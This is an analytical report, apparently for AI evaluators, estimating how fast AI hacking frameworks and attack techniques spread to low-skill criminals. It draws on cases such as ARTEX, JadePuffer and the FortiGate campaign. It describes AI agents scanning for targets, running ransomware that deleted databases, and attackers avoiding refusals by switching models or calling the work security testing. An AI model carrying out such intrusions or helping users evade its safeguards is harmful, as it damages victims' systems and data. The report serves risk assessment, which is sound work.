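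Unit 42 recovered a session from 7 May 2026 in which the agent worked without further instructions, as far as the researchers could tell. The agent began with a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It downloaded a published exploit, found 84 installations online and identified one running a vulnerable version. The attack failed because it needed either a particular setting or a public identifier, and the target had neither.

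The agent then compared ten kinds of software and chose n8n, a program for automating office tasks, because it was popular and had a severe flaw with a published exploit. A search found about 25,000 installations in China. The agent sampled roughly 100, checked about 40 of them and found three with vulnerable versions. The exploit needed a form that accepted files without a login, and none of the three had one. The agent scanned more than 50 others, also without success.

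The attacker had more success working by hand with conventional tools. In separate campaigns, they stole data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler and ran commands on 11 servers that hosted a data analysis program. The attacker describes themselves as a security researcher and maintains a tool that collects news of serious flaws, so they were not a beginner.

Unit 42 says the agent failed narrowly, because weaker settings on the targets would have let it in. That is true of these systems, but a large part of an attacker's job is finding systems with weak settings. The agent's main advantage was speed, as Unit 42 estimates that it did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes. An attacker who can repeat that every day may eventually find a system with settings weak enough to let the agent in.

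The agent also exposed the whole operation when, in response to a command, it started a file server in the attacker's main folder. Anyone who found the server could see the access keys for AI models and other services, exploit scripts, target lists and session records. The attacker had been careful elsewhere, for example by emptying folders after use. Check Point's ten open databases are therefore not strong evidence of inexperience, because a mistake that looks like a beginner's may come from the software, or from an expert who trusted it too much.

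### Which models the attackers chose

The Hermes attacker set up several models, including Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax, but relied on DeepSeek for the automated attacks. They also installed Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and sent their traffic through another company's server to make it harder to trace. Unit 42 found only connection tests in the Claude Code records. It found signs that the attacker had used Codex in folders containing exploits, but the conversations were missing. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believes belonged to the attacker.

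ARTEX users made similar choices. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on the servers that Check Point examined. The FBI attributes their popularity to capability, low cost and a lack of visible refusals when the user presents the work as security testing. Check Point saw refusals only from Anthropic's Opus 5.5, according to Antipov, and the operator responded by switching to Chinese models.

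Refusals therefore affected which model the attackers used more than whether they attacked. Refusals also didn't keep every attacker from using Western models, since the suspect in the South Korean attacks apparently used Claude Code. A framework makes switching easy because the planner, tools and memory stay the same when the user connects a different model. Attackers who switch lose only whatever advantage in ability the best model has over the best one that doesn't refuse their requests.

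### What removing ARTEX achieved

Other people already had copies of ARTEX when its developer removed it from GitHub. Someone posted an English translation the same day. By 24 November the translation had nearly 18,500 stars, about ten times as many as the original had gathered in its first ten weeks, and more than 6,900 forks (copies that their owners can change). For *I'm not going to remove the repository*, Cox (2026) spoke to several people who were still distributing ARTEX on GitHub, and the title comes from one of their answers.

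The removal probably didn't cause much of the growth that followed, although The Hacker News presents the 7,596 new consoles as the opposite of what the removal was supposed to achieve. Of the 8,427 consoles, 831 appeared before 8 October. Fewer than ten a week appeared in August, so nearly all of the 831 must date from September and the first week of October, an average of well over 100 a week. The weekly rate had therefore risen more than tenfold before the developer acted. The removal also came just as the bank attacks were making ARTEX famous, and the publicity would have attracted new users anyway. Nobody knows how many consoles there would have been if the original had stayed online.

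The removal stopped free updates from the original developer, but ARTEX users have depended less on one person than Blackhole's customers did. The security company ReversingLabs analysed 184 copies from 11 different forks, so others were already changing the code. ARTEX also has a paid edition, ARTEX PRO. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft* reports that by 12 November, five weeks after the removal, attackers were using another fork, AntiFox, to steal credentials for Amazon's cloud service.

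ThreatBook had a similar experience with CyberStrikeAI, as independent copies remained after the open-source version ended. In both cases the owner acted only after criminals had begun to use the tool. Removing ARTEX in August, when only a few consoles were appearing each week, might have left fewer people with a copy, although a single copy would have been enough for it to spread again.

Someone who copies an attack framework's code gets every part of the system except access to the model. AI companies can therefore refuse requests and close accounts long after a framework has spread, as OpenAI did with the Hermes attacker. This can slow an attacker down or push them towards a weaker model, but it doesn't work against someone who runs an open-weight model themselves.

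## What low-skill actors achieve with AI tools

Someone who downloads a free attack framework and connects it to a good model has most of an expert's tools but not the expertise. Researchers disagree about how much the missing expertise matters. Academics who study criminal forums found that AI had done little for beginners by the end of 2025. Security companies that investigate break-ins, including Amazon, Sysdig and Cisco, describe people of modest skill doing damage that used to take a team. The answer affects any estimate of the delay. If beginners get much less out of a tool than experts do, they will obtain it before they can do as much harm with it as experts can.

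### What the forums showed up to 2025

The main evidence for a limited effect is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study by researchers at Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde. They searched for AI-related terms in CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between 1 November 2022 (ChatGPT was released that month) and 10 December 2025. A program sorted the threads by topic. Two researchers analysed about 3,200 of them closely, and one also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

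They found a lot of interest in AI but little success among beginners. Coding assistants mainly saved time for people who could already program, because they knew what to ask for and could spot mistakes. Low-skill actors got little from them compared with ready-made scripts, which forum members had sold or given away for years. A beginner who already has a working script has little reason to ask a model for an untested one. AI did help with work that was already automated and earned little per victim or page, such as filling websites with text to attract advertising money, running social media bots and some romance fraud. In May 2026, the University of Edinburgh quoted Collier's advice to industry, "don't panic yet".

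Criminal chatbots, which sellers advertised as models without safeguards, were discussed more than they were used. Forum members mostly asked for free access or speculated about what the chatbots might do. The apparent developers of one well-known product admitted that people could get the same or better results from ChatGPT. Lin and colleagues studied this market in 2023 for *Malla* (2024). According to Hughes and colleagues' summary, the 212 services in that study ran on only eight underlying systems. The services were not pure fraud, since Lin and colleagues got basic malicious code and phishing emails from them, but customers were largely paying for repackaged access to existing systems.

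Gibson (2026), in *AI-driven cybercrime moves into operational mainstream*, reports that the security company Flashpoint tracked more than 22 million illicit discussions involving criminal AI toolkits. But in the forum study, WormGPT, one of the best-known criminal chatbots, never came up in more than about 25 threads at a time. The two counts cover different places and probably define a discussion differently. Neither measures use, since a post asking for free access counts as much as one describing a successful attack.

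The forum study covers only forums that anyone can join, so it misses invitation-only groups and private chats. People with a profitable method may also keep quiet about it, although Hughes and colleagues argue that if such a method existed, somebody would have started selling tools or guides based on it.

The timing is a bigger problem for applying the study to late 2026. When the data end, HexStrike AI had been public for about four months and CyberStrikeAI for one, and ARTEX did not exist. The first models that could make good use of very large token budgets had just come out. The study therefore covers a period when a beginner typically had a chatbot or a coding assistant, and it provides almost no evidence about what beginners do with an attack framework. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that a major innovation could still change the situation in 2026.

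The forum study used a language model to pick out threads about AI-assisted coding. These threads were longer and more obviously relevant than a random sample, and used alone they would have given a misleading picture of what forum members were doing. Security companies' case reports, which are the evidence on the other side, have the same bias, because a company has good reason to publish an attack in which AI was prominent and little reason to publish the many others.

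### Six hundred firewalls

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes one of the best-documented cases of an attacker with limited skill getting real help from AI, the FortiGate campaign linked to CyberStrikeAI. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker, or possibly a small group, got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, or about 15 a day. The attacker got in through login pages that the firewalls' owners had left open to the internet with weak passwords and no second login step, and did not exploit any flaw in the firewalls.

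The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write scripts, plan the attacks and supply commands. Using passwords stored on the firewalls, the attacker entered the networks behind them and copied the full set of account credentials from several organisations. The attacker also targeted backup servers, as ransomware gangs often do before encrypting data, but AWS does not report that any ransomware followed.

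The attacker's own notes, which record repeated failures, are the best evidence for Amazon's low-to-medium rating of the attacker's skill. The AI-written commands were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled whenever a network differed from the plan. They could not compile a custom exploit or work out why an attack had failed, and they almost never succeeded with anything beyond the simplest attack routes. When they encountered a well-protected network, they moved on to an easier one.

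When easy targets are plentiful, an attacker loses little by moving on from a difficult one. Sanabria argues that easy targets have long outnumbered the attackers with time to exploit them. If so, a tool that supplies only labour can increase the total harm even if it never helps anyone break into a difficult target.

The attack plans also cited academic research on AI hacking agents. AWS takes this as a sign that the attacker follows the literature, though the model that wrote the plans may have added the citations itself. If a model can turn a paper into a working program, beginners might be able to use some techniques that no one has yet built into a tool.

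AI can also help unskilled sellers. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a developer based in Britain had used Claude to write ransomware and had offered it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the developer could not have written or repaired core parts, such as the encryption, without the model. The case shows that someone can sell malware they don't understand, but it doesn't show that buyers got it to work. Anthropic's later report on AI-assisted espionage is weaker evidence about beginners because it concerns a much more capable group. Hughes and colleagues note that the group used AI to run ordinary open-source tools at greater scale, and that critics pointed to a high failure rate.

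### The ransomware that lost its own key

In the FortiGate campaign, a person still had to carry out much of the plan. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the security company Sysdig considers the first documented ransomware attack run by an AI agent from start to finish. The agent broke in through Langflow, the program that the Hermes agent had attacked unsuccessfully in May, and then moved to a separate database server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted the originals, along with whole databases.

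Over the operation, the agent ran more than 600 distinct pieces of code. When it created an administrator account and its password didn't work, it found the likely cause and produced corrected code 31 seconds after the failed login. It then rebuilt the account and logged in. The FortiGate attacker had been unable to make this kind of repair.

The attack failed as extortion. The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it or sent it anywhere, so a victim who paid could not have recovered the records. The payment address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, but it also belongs to a live wallet. Clark cannot tell whether the model reproduced the address from its training data or the operator controls it. The agent's code mentioned a backup of the deleted data, but Sysdig found no evidence of one.

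Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who points out that a person was directing the agent and that the mistakes look like an amateur's. The operator may also have supplied the password for the database server, the most valuable item in the attack, since Sysdig never found out where the agent got it.

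The mistakes reduced the operator's chance of being paid but did not protect the victim. Losing the key made the damage permanent. An evaluator who counts only attacks that earn money would miss this case.

The operator also fixed the main error quickly. On 20 July, less than three weeks after the first report, *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) described a second attack with the same contact address. This time the agent used a purpose-built ransomware program that targeted about 180 file types, including trained AI models. The program protected its encryption key so that the operator could later unlock the files. Clark does not establish who wrote the program. The operator may have bought it, found help or given a model better instructions. The operator may also have learned of the original mistake from Sysdig's first report, which explained it.

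The second attack came through the same Langflow server as the first. Clark mentions text planted for the agent to read, so the server was probably a decoy set up by researchers. That makes the case good evidence of what the operator's tools could do by July, but not evidence that the operator ever made money.

### Novices and experts in the same logs

AI coding agents keep records of what their users type, and some attackers leave these records on computers that anyone can access. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, collected many of these records for *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026). According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), hackers at every skill level mostly used closed commercial models. In these logs, novices and experts were therefore working with similar tools.

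| User, as Talos assessed them | What they built | What broke | Who could repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator with little understanding of programming | A tool for flooding websites with traffic from nearly 2,000 hijacked Android TVs | Devices failed to connect, and the program was too large for its server | Only the model, which increasingly objected to the work |
| A bulk mailer, skilled with email but not with code | A system for testing tens of millions of email addresses | Messages failed a basic authenticity check throughout, and the delivery figures were wrong | The user noticed the problems, and the model tried to fix them |
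| A junior security tester and weaker programmer | A program for guessing passwords | About 1.9 million guesses found no password | The model repaired the code, but the user had no better approach |
| A credential thief, an intermediate operator with less coding skill | A system that collected data from 54 targets | Some features did not work as advertised | Unclear, because no conversations survived |

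The bulk mailer's case shows how much subject knowledge helps. When a report listed 2,050 messages sent and 2,050 delivered, the mailer recognised that the figures were too good to be true and made the model investigate. Someone who knew nothing about email would probably have accepted the report. Much of the model's subsequent work was fixing faults that its own earlier changes had caused.

Experts got far more out of the models. The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus divided attacks among more than a dozen specialised agents and used 15 written procedures for the stages of an attack. The toolkit could run an attack without human help, from searching for an entry point to maintaining lasting access. The operators broke into a series of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia.

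The closest like-for-like comparison comes from people seeking bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report security flaws. One apparently legitimate researcher gave the model a list of permitted targets, a testing procedure and rules for keeping evidence. This produced more than 40 catalogued findings, each with a draft report. Another user told the model to look for serious flaws of every kind, be creative and use as few tokens as possible. Cisco Talos expects reports produced with the second user's approach to have little value because the sender can't answer questions about them.

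Talos concludes that a user's existing skill largely determines what they achieve with AI. The logs support this, but they don't compare people who have a model with similar people who don't, as an uplift trial would. The experts may also have had more time and money, and the sample leaves out attackers who were careful enough to protect their logs.

The table also suggests that "low-skill" is too broad a description. Three of the four users already knew something about email, security testing or running an intrusion, but lacked programming skills. AI seems to have helped most when users had some of the skills a job required and it supplied the rest.

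The findings on safeguards seem to conflict. In the forum study, Hughes and colleagues found that safeguards made misuse costly and tiresome enough to hold beginners back, while Talos found in the logs that they gave little protection. Selection probably explains part of the difference, because the forums include people who gave up and the logs come mostly from people who carried on. Even in the logs, the operator with the hijacked televisions spent much of the time arguing with the model.

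### How prompts spread and expire

Much of the experts' advantage came from their instructions, which are text and easy to copy. In Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, Walton describes hacker forums where people regularly compare models and share prompting strategies. Hughes and colleagues had seen very little of this by the end of 2025, apart from attempts to get past safeguards. The practice may have grown in 2026, or Walton may be watching different forums.

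Instruction files can carry more knowledge than a single prompt. A coding agent reads such a file at the start of each session, so the user doesn't have to repeat the instructions. The credential thief's file had instructions to start several research agents before writing any code, and rules for recording results. A file like this contains working habits that an expert might have taken years to learn. Talos does not show attackers sharing these files, but its researchers found them on exposed computers, where other people could find them too.

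Criminals can also pay for the knowledge. Axios reports that underground markets sell altered models and AI hacking services. The security company ZeroFox, writing about the first half of 2026, had not yet seen anyone sell a packaged kit for attacks by AI agents, but beginners could already get such kits for free, as HexStrike AI and CyberStrikeAI had been available since 2025.

A copied prompt can lose its value quickly. Developers update their safeguards, and forum members complained after late 2024 that prompts for bypassing them usually worked for a week at most. Ordinary prompts also become less useful when developers build the technique into the model, as they did with step-by-step reasoning, or when the next model lacks the weakness that the prompt made up for.

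If a prompt works for one week but takes three weeks to reach beginners, it will have stopped working by the time they get it. Its inventor understands why it worked and can write another, while the people who copied it have to wait. A framework lasts longer because most of it still works when the model changes, and one maintainer can update the prompts for everybody. Prompts for an open-weight model also last, since a downloaded model stays the same, but they become less valuable as better models appear.

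### Which skills the tools replace

By late 2026, AI tools could write routine code, run standard attack software and test huge numbers of targets. In a campaign that used Cairn, agents tried to breach more than 1,200 websites and succeeded with about 100, for roughly $5,000 in tokens (Forlini, 2026, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*). The hacker had no more work to do after starting the agents.

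During the year, AI tools seem to have taken over the work of diagnosing ordinary failures from their users. In February the FortiGate attacker was stuck when a planned attack failed, and by July the JadePuffer agent was correcting its own mistakes in seconds. The comparison is loose because the attackers, models and targets all differed, but it fits the wider change from assistants that suggest a command to agents that run it and read the result.

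There is less evidence that beginners can now get into well-protected systems. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen this rise since September, but that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The agency said the AI frameworks were fast, thorough and cheap, but gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker lacked. They may still give beginners new capabilities, since a typical attacker is not a beginner. In an earlier assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC predicted that AI tools would very probably make intrusion possible for a wider range of people.

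Experts also still seem to have an advantage in finding new flaws. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned of a coming wave of software updates and attributed it to the use of AI by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*.

Low-skill actors' judgement about results has changed least. In the first attack, the JadePuffer operator apparently didn't check that the key had been saved, and one ARTEX user let agents go on reporting thefts that hadn't happened. But such errors are easy to prevent in software, and once a developer adds the checks to a framework, every user of the new version has them.

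## Turning the cases into an estimate of the delay

The exploit kits, leaks and AI attack frameworks provide a scattered set of dates, and an evaluator needs to turn them into a number of weeks. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose comparable cases. For a new scaffold, the closest comparisons are finished programs that people can run without rewriting them. A technique that exists only as a paper or a single prompt needs different comparisons.
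2. For each case, date the private period, the adoption delay and the spread delay.
3. Record missing dates as missing. If a source gives only a month or a quarter, write down the earliest and latest dates it allows.
4. Summarise each interval separately, as a median and a range. Hardly any case has all its dates, so an estimate based only on complete cases would have almost no data.
5. Add up the intervals that still lie ahead for the technique, and check whether low-skill actors can get a model good enough to use it with.

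### The dated cases

Criminals wrote some of these tools, so malicious use began before the leak. For these tools, the adoption delay ends when someone else first uses them. A failed attack also counts as use, because failures and successes often occur close together. For example, attackers in a campaign using Cairn got access or data at 10 of at least 19 targets (Zorz, 2026, *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*).

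| Case | Private period | Adoption delay | Spread delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| phf flaw, 1996 | Missing | Missing | About 6 months, counted from disclosure |
| Hacking Team's Flash exploits, 2015 | Missing | 1 day | None to about 2 months, depending on the kit |
| Mirai source code, 2016 | Under 2 months | 21 days | About 5 weeks to the first rental offers |
| EternalBlue, 2017 | Over 5 years | 18 days | About 2 weeks to a free toolkit |
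| Maze's data-theft method, 2019 | None | 1 to 5 months | 8 to 13 months to half of all attacks |
| Babuk builder, 2021 | About 6 months | A few days | Missing |
| Babuk source code, 2021 | About 8 months | 42 days | Missing |
| LockBit 3.0 builder, 2022 | 3 months | 7 days | Missing |
| Coruna, 2025 | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| HexStrike AI, 2025 | Missing | 30 days or less | Missing |
| Villager, 2025 | Missing | No misuse recorded in 2 months | Missing |
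| CyberStrikeAI, 2025 | Missing | 64 days | Missing |
| Cairn, 2026 | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| ARTEX, 2026 | Missing | About 32 days or less | At least 2 months |

Nine tools have a usable adoption delay. If we count "a few days" as three and treat each upper limit as the delay itself, the delays are 1, 3, 7, 18, 21, 30, 32, 42 and 64 days. The median is 21 days, and the middle five values range from 7 to 32 days.

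The median doesn't depend much on the doubtful dates. The FBI and Greig disagree about the month of ARTEX's release, but even if the true delay was one day, the median would only fall to 18 days. Adding Maze's method, which took other gangs at least a month to copy, would raise it to between three and four weeks. The longest delay, for CyberStrikeAI, is counted to the start of the FortiGate campaign. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* reports that the company began to see a group of computers running the tool on 20 January, and counting to that date instead would make the delay 73 days.

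The median delay is under two weeks for the six older tools and about a month for the three AI frameworks. Three cases are too few to establish a difference, but one would be plausible, because most of the older tools had already worked in attacks when they became public, whereas criminals first had to find out whether a new AI framework was any good.

Five cases have a known private period, with a median of about six months. All five are secrets that got out, so the sample leaves out secrets that experts kept. The studies of zero-days found longer averages, from about ten months to almost seven years. Nobody has established how long any of the AI frameworks stayed private.

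The evidence is weakest for the spread delay, because no case has a reliable date for when use became common among low-skill actors. The two-month figure for ARTEX is a minimum, because it comes from counts of consoles, many of which did not belong to low-skill criminals. Beginners were also probably slower than other attackers to copy Maze's method.

Frameworks also spread at very different speeds. Team Cymru had seen CyberStrikeAI on 21 internet addresses by the time it was 110 days old, most of them in China, Singapore and Hong Kong, according to The Hacker News (2026). The Hacker News reported a count of 8,427 addresses for ARTEX at about 117 days old. The two counts used different methods, but that is unlikely to account for a 400-fold difference.

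For a technique that is already public, adding the median adoption delay of 3 weeks to the minimum spread delay of about 8 weeks gives a fast estimate of about 11 weeks. Adding CyberStrikeAI's 9 weeks to the minimum of 35 weeks for Maze's method gives a slow estimate of 44 weeks. The typical exploit in Allodi's market first appeared in a kit 42 weeks after disclosure, which is close to the slow estimate.

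### How the dates can mislead

The most serious error is to choose only tools that became notorious. Someone who compiles a list from news reports will find tools that criminals adopted quickly, because slow or failed adoption rarely makes the news. A list in which nearly every tool has a date of first misuse is a sign of this error. The remedy is to start from a list of publications and track every tool they describe, including the obscure ones.

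Another error is to measure the delay only up to a skilled actor's first use of the tool. The first known users were probably skilled if they rewrote the code, as the Dyn attackers did with Mirai, or had been breaking into networks for years. A column in SC Media makes a related mistake about CyberStrikeAI. It points out that older security-testing tools, such as Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, took many years to become standard equipment for attackers, while criminals were using CyberStrikeAI within weeks. This compares common use of the old tools with first use of the new one, so it can't show that the spread has sped up, although it may well have.

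Late detection makes the measured adoption delay longer and the measured spread delay shorter. One sign of late detection is that the first public reports already describe several attackers. In October 2026, *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) identified more than 20 exposed control panels that were probably in malicious use. A day later, *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) reported at least three groups of attackers. Misuse must have begun some time before these reports, so the date of either article would be a poor estimate of when it began.

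Security companies also have an interest in alarming findings. *ARTEX and AI Attack Tools* (Lake, 2026) argues that the spread of ARTEX shows why companies need data from first-party internet scanning, which Lake's employer, Censys, sells. This interest affects which counts get published and how prominently, though it is no reason to think the company's counts are wrong. A typical sign of this influence is a large number that nobody has linked to attacks. Snorre found that many of the exposed Cairn panels apparently belonged to legitimate testers.

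A number can look better supported than it is when several sources repeat it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), for example, takes its figure of 8,427 consoles from The Hacker News. An analyst should trace each number to whoever did the counting and use it only once.

### Tools that nobody has misused yet

The security website AppSec Santa counted at least 39 open-source projects for AI penetration testing by April 2026. Investigators have documented criminal use of only a handful. Criminals may start using some of the others next month, so their adoption delays are unknown, but each must be longer than the time somebody has been watching the tool. Statisticians call this right-censoring. Leaving these tools out makes the delay look too short, just as a study of light bulbs would underestimate how long they last if it included only those that had already failed.

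The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool of survival analysis, keeps them in. At each misuse date, the analyst divides the number of tools newly misused, d, by the number still under observation and not yet misused, n. The share of tools that have escaped misuse up to time t is then the product of the shares that escaped at each earlier date:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

The example below uses the nine dated tools, Villager, and six hypothetical tools with no misuse seen in 26 weeks of observation. It groups the dates into periods to save space, which doesn't change the result here.

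| Days since publication | Newly misused | Still under observation | Not yet misused, all 16 tools | Not yet misused, nine dated tools only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 | 16 | 81% | 67% |
| 8–21 | 2 | 13 | 69% | 44% |
| 22–35 | 2 | 11 | 56% | 22% |
| 36–42 | 1 | 9 | 50% | 11% |
| 43–77 | 1 | 7 | 43% | 0% |

Eight tools remain under observation after day 42. The available record of Villager ends at about day 60, so seven remain when criminals first use CyberStrikeAI on day 64. Villager still counts in every earlier row because it had not been misused before its record ended.

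The median is the day on which the share of tools not yet misused falls to half. It is day 21 for the nine dated tools and day 42 for all 16, so including the seven tools without recorded misuse doubles the estimate. With ten invented tools instead of six, about 55% of the tools would still not have been misused after 26 weeks, and the median would fall beyond the end of the data.

The method assumes that tools that drop out would later have been misused at the same rate as the rest, and that somebody would have noticed the misuse. Both assumptions are doubtful for obscure frameworks. Few investigators look for them, so some of the 39 projects may have criminal users nobody has recorded.

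The estimate also depends on whether the evaluator is asking about a tool or a technique. Many of the 39 projects share designs, since AppSec Santa sorts them into six types, and criminals need only one good tool to get the technique. If three frameworks contain the same technique, and each independently has a 50% chance of going six weeks without misuse, the probability that all three do is 0.5³, or 12.5%. The longer, corrected median is therefore the better guide to when criminals will use a particular program, but three weeks is still a reasonable estimate for a technique that several popular programs contain.

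### The wait for a capable model

A scaffold is of little use without a model that can do the work. If low-skill actors can subscribe to the model under test and get past its refusals, they don't have to wait for a model. If the developer keeps them out, they have to wait for an equally capable open-weight model to be released.

The research group Epoch AI estimated this lag for January to May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three in an analysis that ended in October 2025. The test is generous because it counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it outscores the closed one in as few as 5% of simulated comparisons. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have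 a higher score, the lag was six months.

Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a separate result for hacking from October 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses the institute's own hacking tasks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 public and private benchmarks.

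| Source | What it measures | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months (6 by the stricter test) |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
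| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that developers of open-weight models tune them to public tests, a problem Epoch AI also mentions. Developers of closed models also keep some of their best models unreleased, and these comparisons leave those out. For hacking, Epoch AI's 6 to 7 months is probably the best current figure. It is the most recent, and both government bodies matched GLM-5.2 to closed models that came out before April 2026, when two new closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. But AISI made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' best performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

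Low-skill actors wait for a model and a technique at the same time, so if both waits start on the same day, the total delay is the longer of the two rather than their sum. If the technique takes 11 weeks to reach them and a model takes 26 to 30, they have both after 26 to 30 weeks. A well-guarded closed model can therefore delay them more than a secret scaffold does. But once the wait ends, the danger comes from another developer's open-weight model, and withdrawing the closed model does not reduce it.

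Price adds little to the delay. AISI paid about $85 to run a 100-million-token simulated attack with either of two closed Claude models. It estimated the same run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. In another of Epoch AI's tests, the newer GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

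Someone who runs a model at home, where no company can monitor its use, has to accept a weaker one. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag in practice might be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks.

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri then estimated the computing power needed for disinformation, voice fraud and similar campaigns. Ten older data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars in total second-hand, would be enough for any of them. This shows that criminals can afford the hardware, but Puri acknowledges that it doesn't show that models of this size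 do the job well enough. None of the campaigns involved working through a company's network, which is much harder for a small model than writing a fraudulent message.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why such lags can persist while everyone's abilities grow. It writes a model's performance as p = f(i), where i is the money spent on training compute and f improves over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. As f improves, a given level of performance costs less each year (the access effect) and a given budget buys better performance (the performance effect). Small spenders therefore reach last year's best level after large spenders have moved past it.

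The access effect gives a simple formula for the wait. If a capability costs C today, an actor can spend B, and the cost falls by a factor of g each year, then

wait in years = log(C/B) / log(g)

Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier that cost about $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell 200-fold in four years, or about 3.8-fold a year. If it fell at a steady rate, someone with $50 would have waited about two and a quarter years to afford the training. Low-skill actors rarely train models, but the price of using them has fallen too. Epoch AI found that the price per token at a given level of performance dropped more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

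An evaluator therefore needs to know more than the steady lag between leaders and followers. Most harms require some fixed level of ability, and once cheap models reach it, people can use them to cause those harms even if better models exist. Pilz and colleagues note that leaders lose their advantage where performance has a ceiling. Breaking into a firewall with a weak password may be such a case, since an excellent model can't do much more there than an adequate one.

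### The share of a model's service life

The delay matters only in relation to how long people can use the model. If a model is in service for L weeks and a technique takes D weeks from the model's release to reach low-skill actors, they have the technique for this share of the model's service life:

share = max(0, (L − D)/L)

The maximum keeps the share from going negative when the developer withdraws the model before the technique arrives. If a model is in service for 26 weeks and experts publish the technique on the day of the model's release, the fast estimate of 11 weeks gives a share of (26 − 11)/26, or 58%. If they keep the technique private for 26 weeks after the release, D rises to 37 and the share is zero. If they publish it five weeks before the release, D falls to 6 and the share is 77%.

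| Service life | Fast spread, public technique (D = 11) | Fast spread, private for 26 weeks (D = 37) | Slow spread, public technique (D = 44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| 52 weeks | 79% | 29% | 15% |
| 104 weeks | 89% | 64% | 58% |

The share measures time rather than harm. Attackers may do most of their damage in the first weeks after a technique reaches them, before defenders adapt, or much later, when there are more attackers.

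L should be the whole time that people can use the model, including the months after a better one overtakes it. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that models since early 2024 have typically held first place in Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks. Setting L = 7 with D = 11 would give a share of zero, which would be falsely reassuring because a model usually stays available after it loses first place.

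Open-weight models have no such end date, because the developer can't recall the copies. L is therefore indefinite, and as it grows, (L − D)/L approaches 100% for any finite delay, even one of several years. People may stop using an old open-weight model, but usually because they have found a better one.

### Firm figures and guesses

The firmest finding is that some malicious actor starts using a popular, ready-made attack tool within weeks of its publication. All nine tools with known dates were in use within about ten weeks, although they are a biased sample. The finding that open-weight models trail closed ones by months rather than years is also well established, because several groups got similar results with different tests.

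The three-week median is less certain. It is sound for tools that became famous but too short for published tools in general. The 26-week private period is largely a guess, because it comes from five older cases, none of which involved an AI framework. The eight-week spread delay is also a guess, and probably too short.

The guesses affect the result most. For a model in service for 26 weeks, lengthening the adoption delay from one week to five lowers the share from 65% to 50%, and lengthening the spread delay from 8 weeks to 35 lowers it from 58% to zero.

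## Whether the estimate applies to biology and chemistry

The estimate is based entirely on computer crime, but many capability evaluations test whether a model can help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Exploit kits and ransomware spread through markets, where developers earned money from repeat customers. Nobody has found a comparable market for biological or chemical weapons, so each part of the estimate needs to be checked separately.

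### Software, materials, feedback and attempts

Elicitation methods are as easy to copy in biology as in hacking, because many of the methods are the same. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small test in which a researcher put one harmless question about laboratory methods to six models. The models ran inside Pi, a general-purpose agent program, with add-ons for finding and reading papers. One closed model refused, and the others took between 3 and 27 minutes. An expert colleague scored the best open-weight answers at 85%, and one of those answers cost five cents. One question and one judge are too few to show which model is best, but the researcher evidently didn't need a scaffold built for biology. Specialised scaffolds can add more and, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), can even produce help that the model alone would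 refuse.

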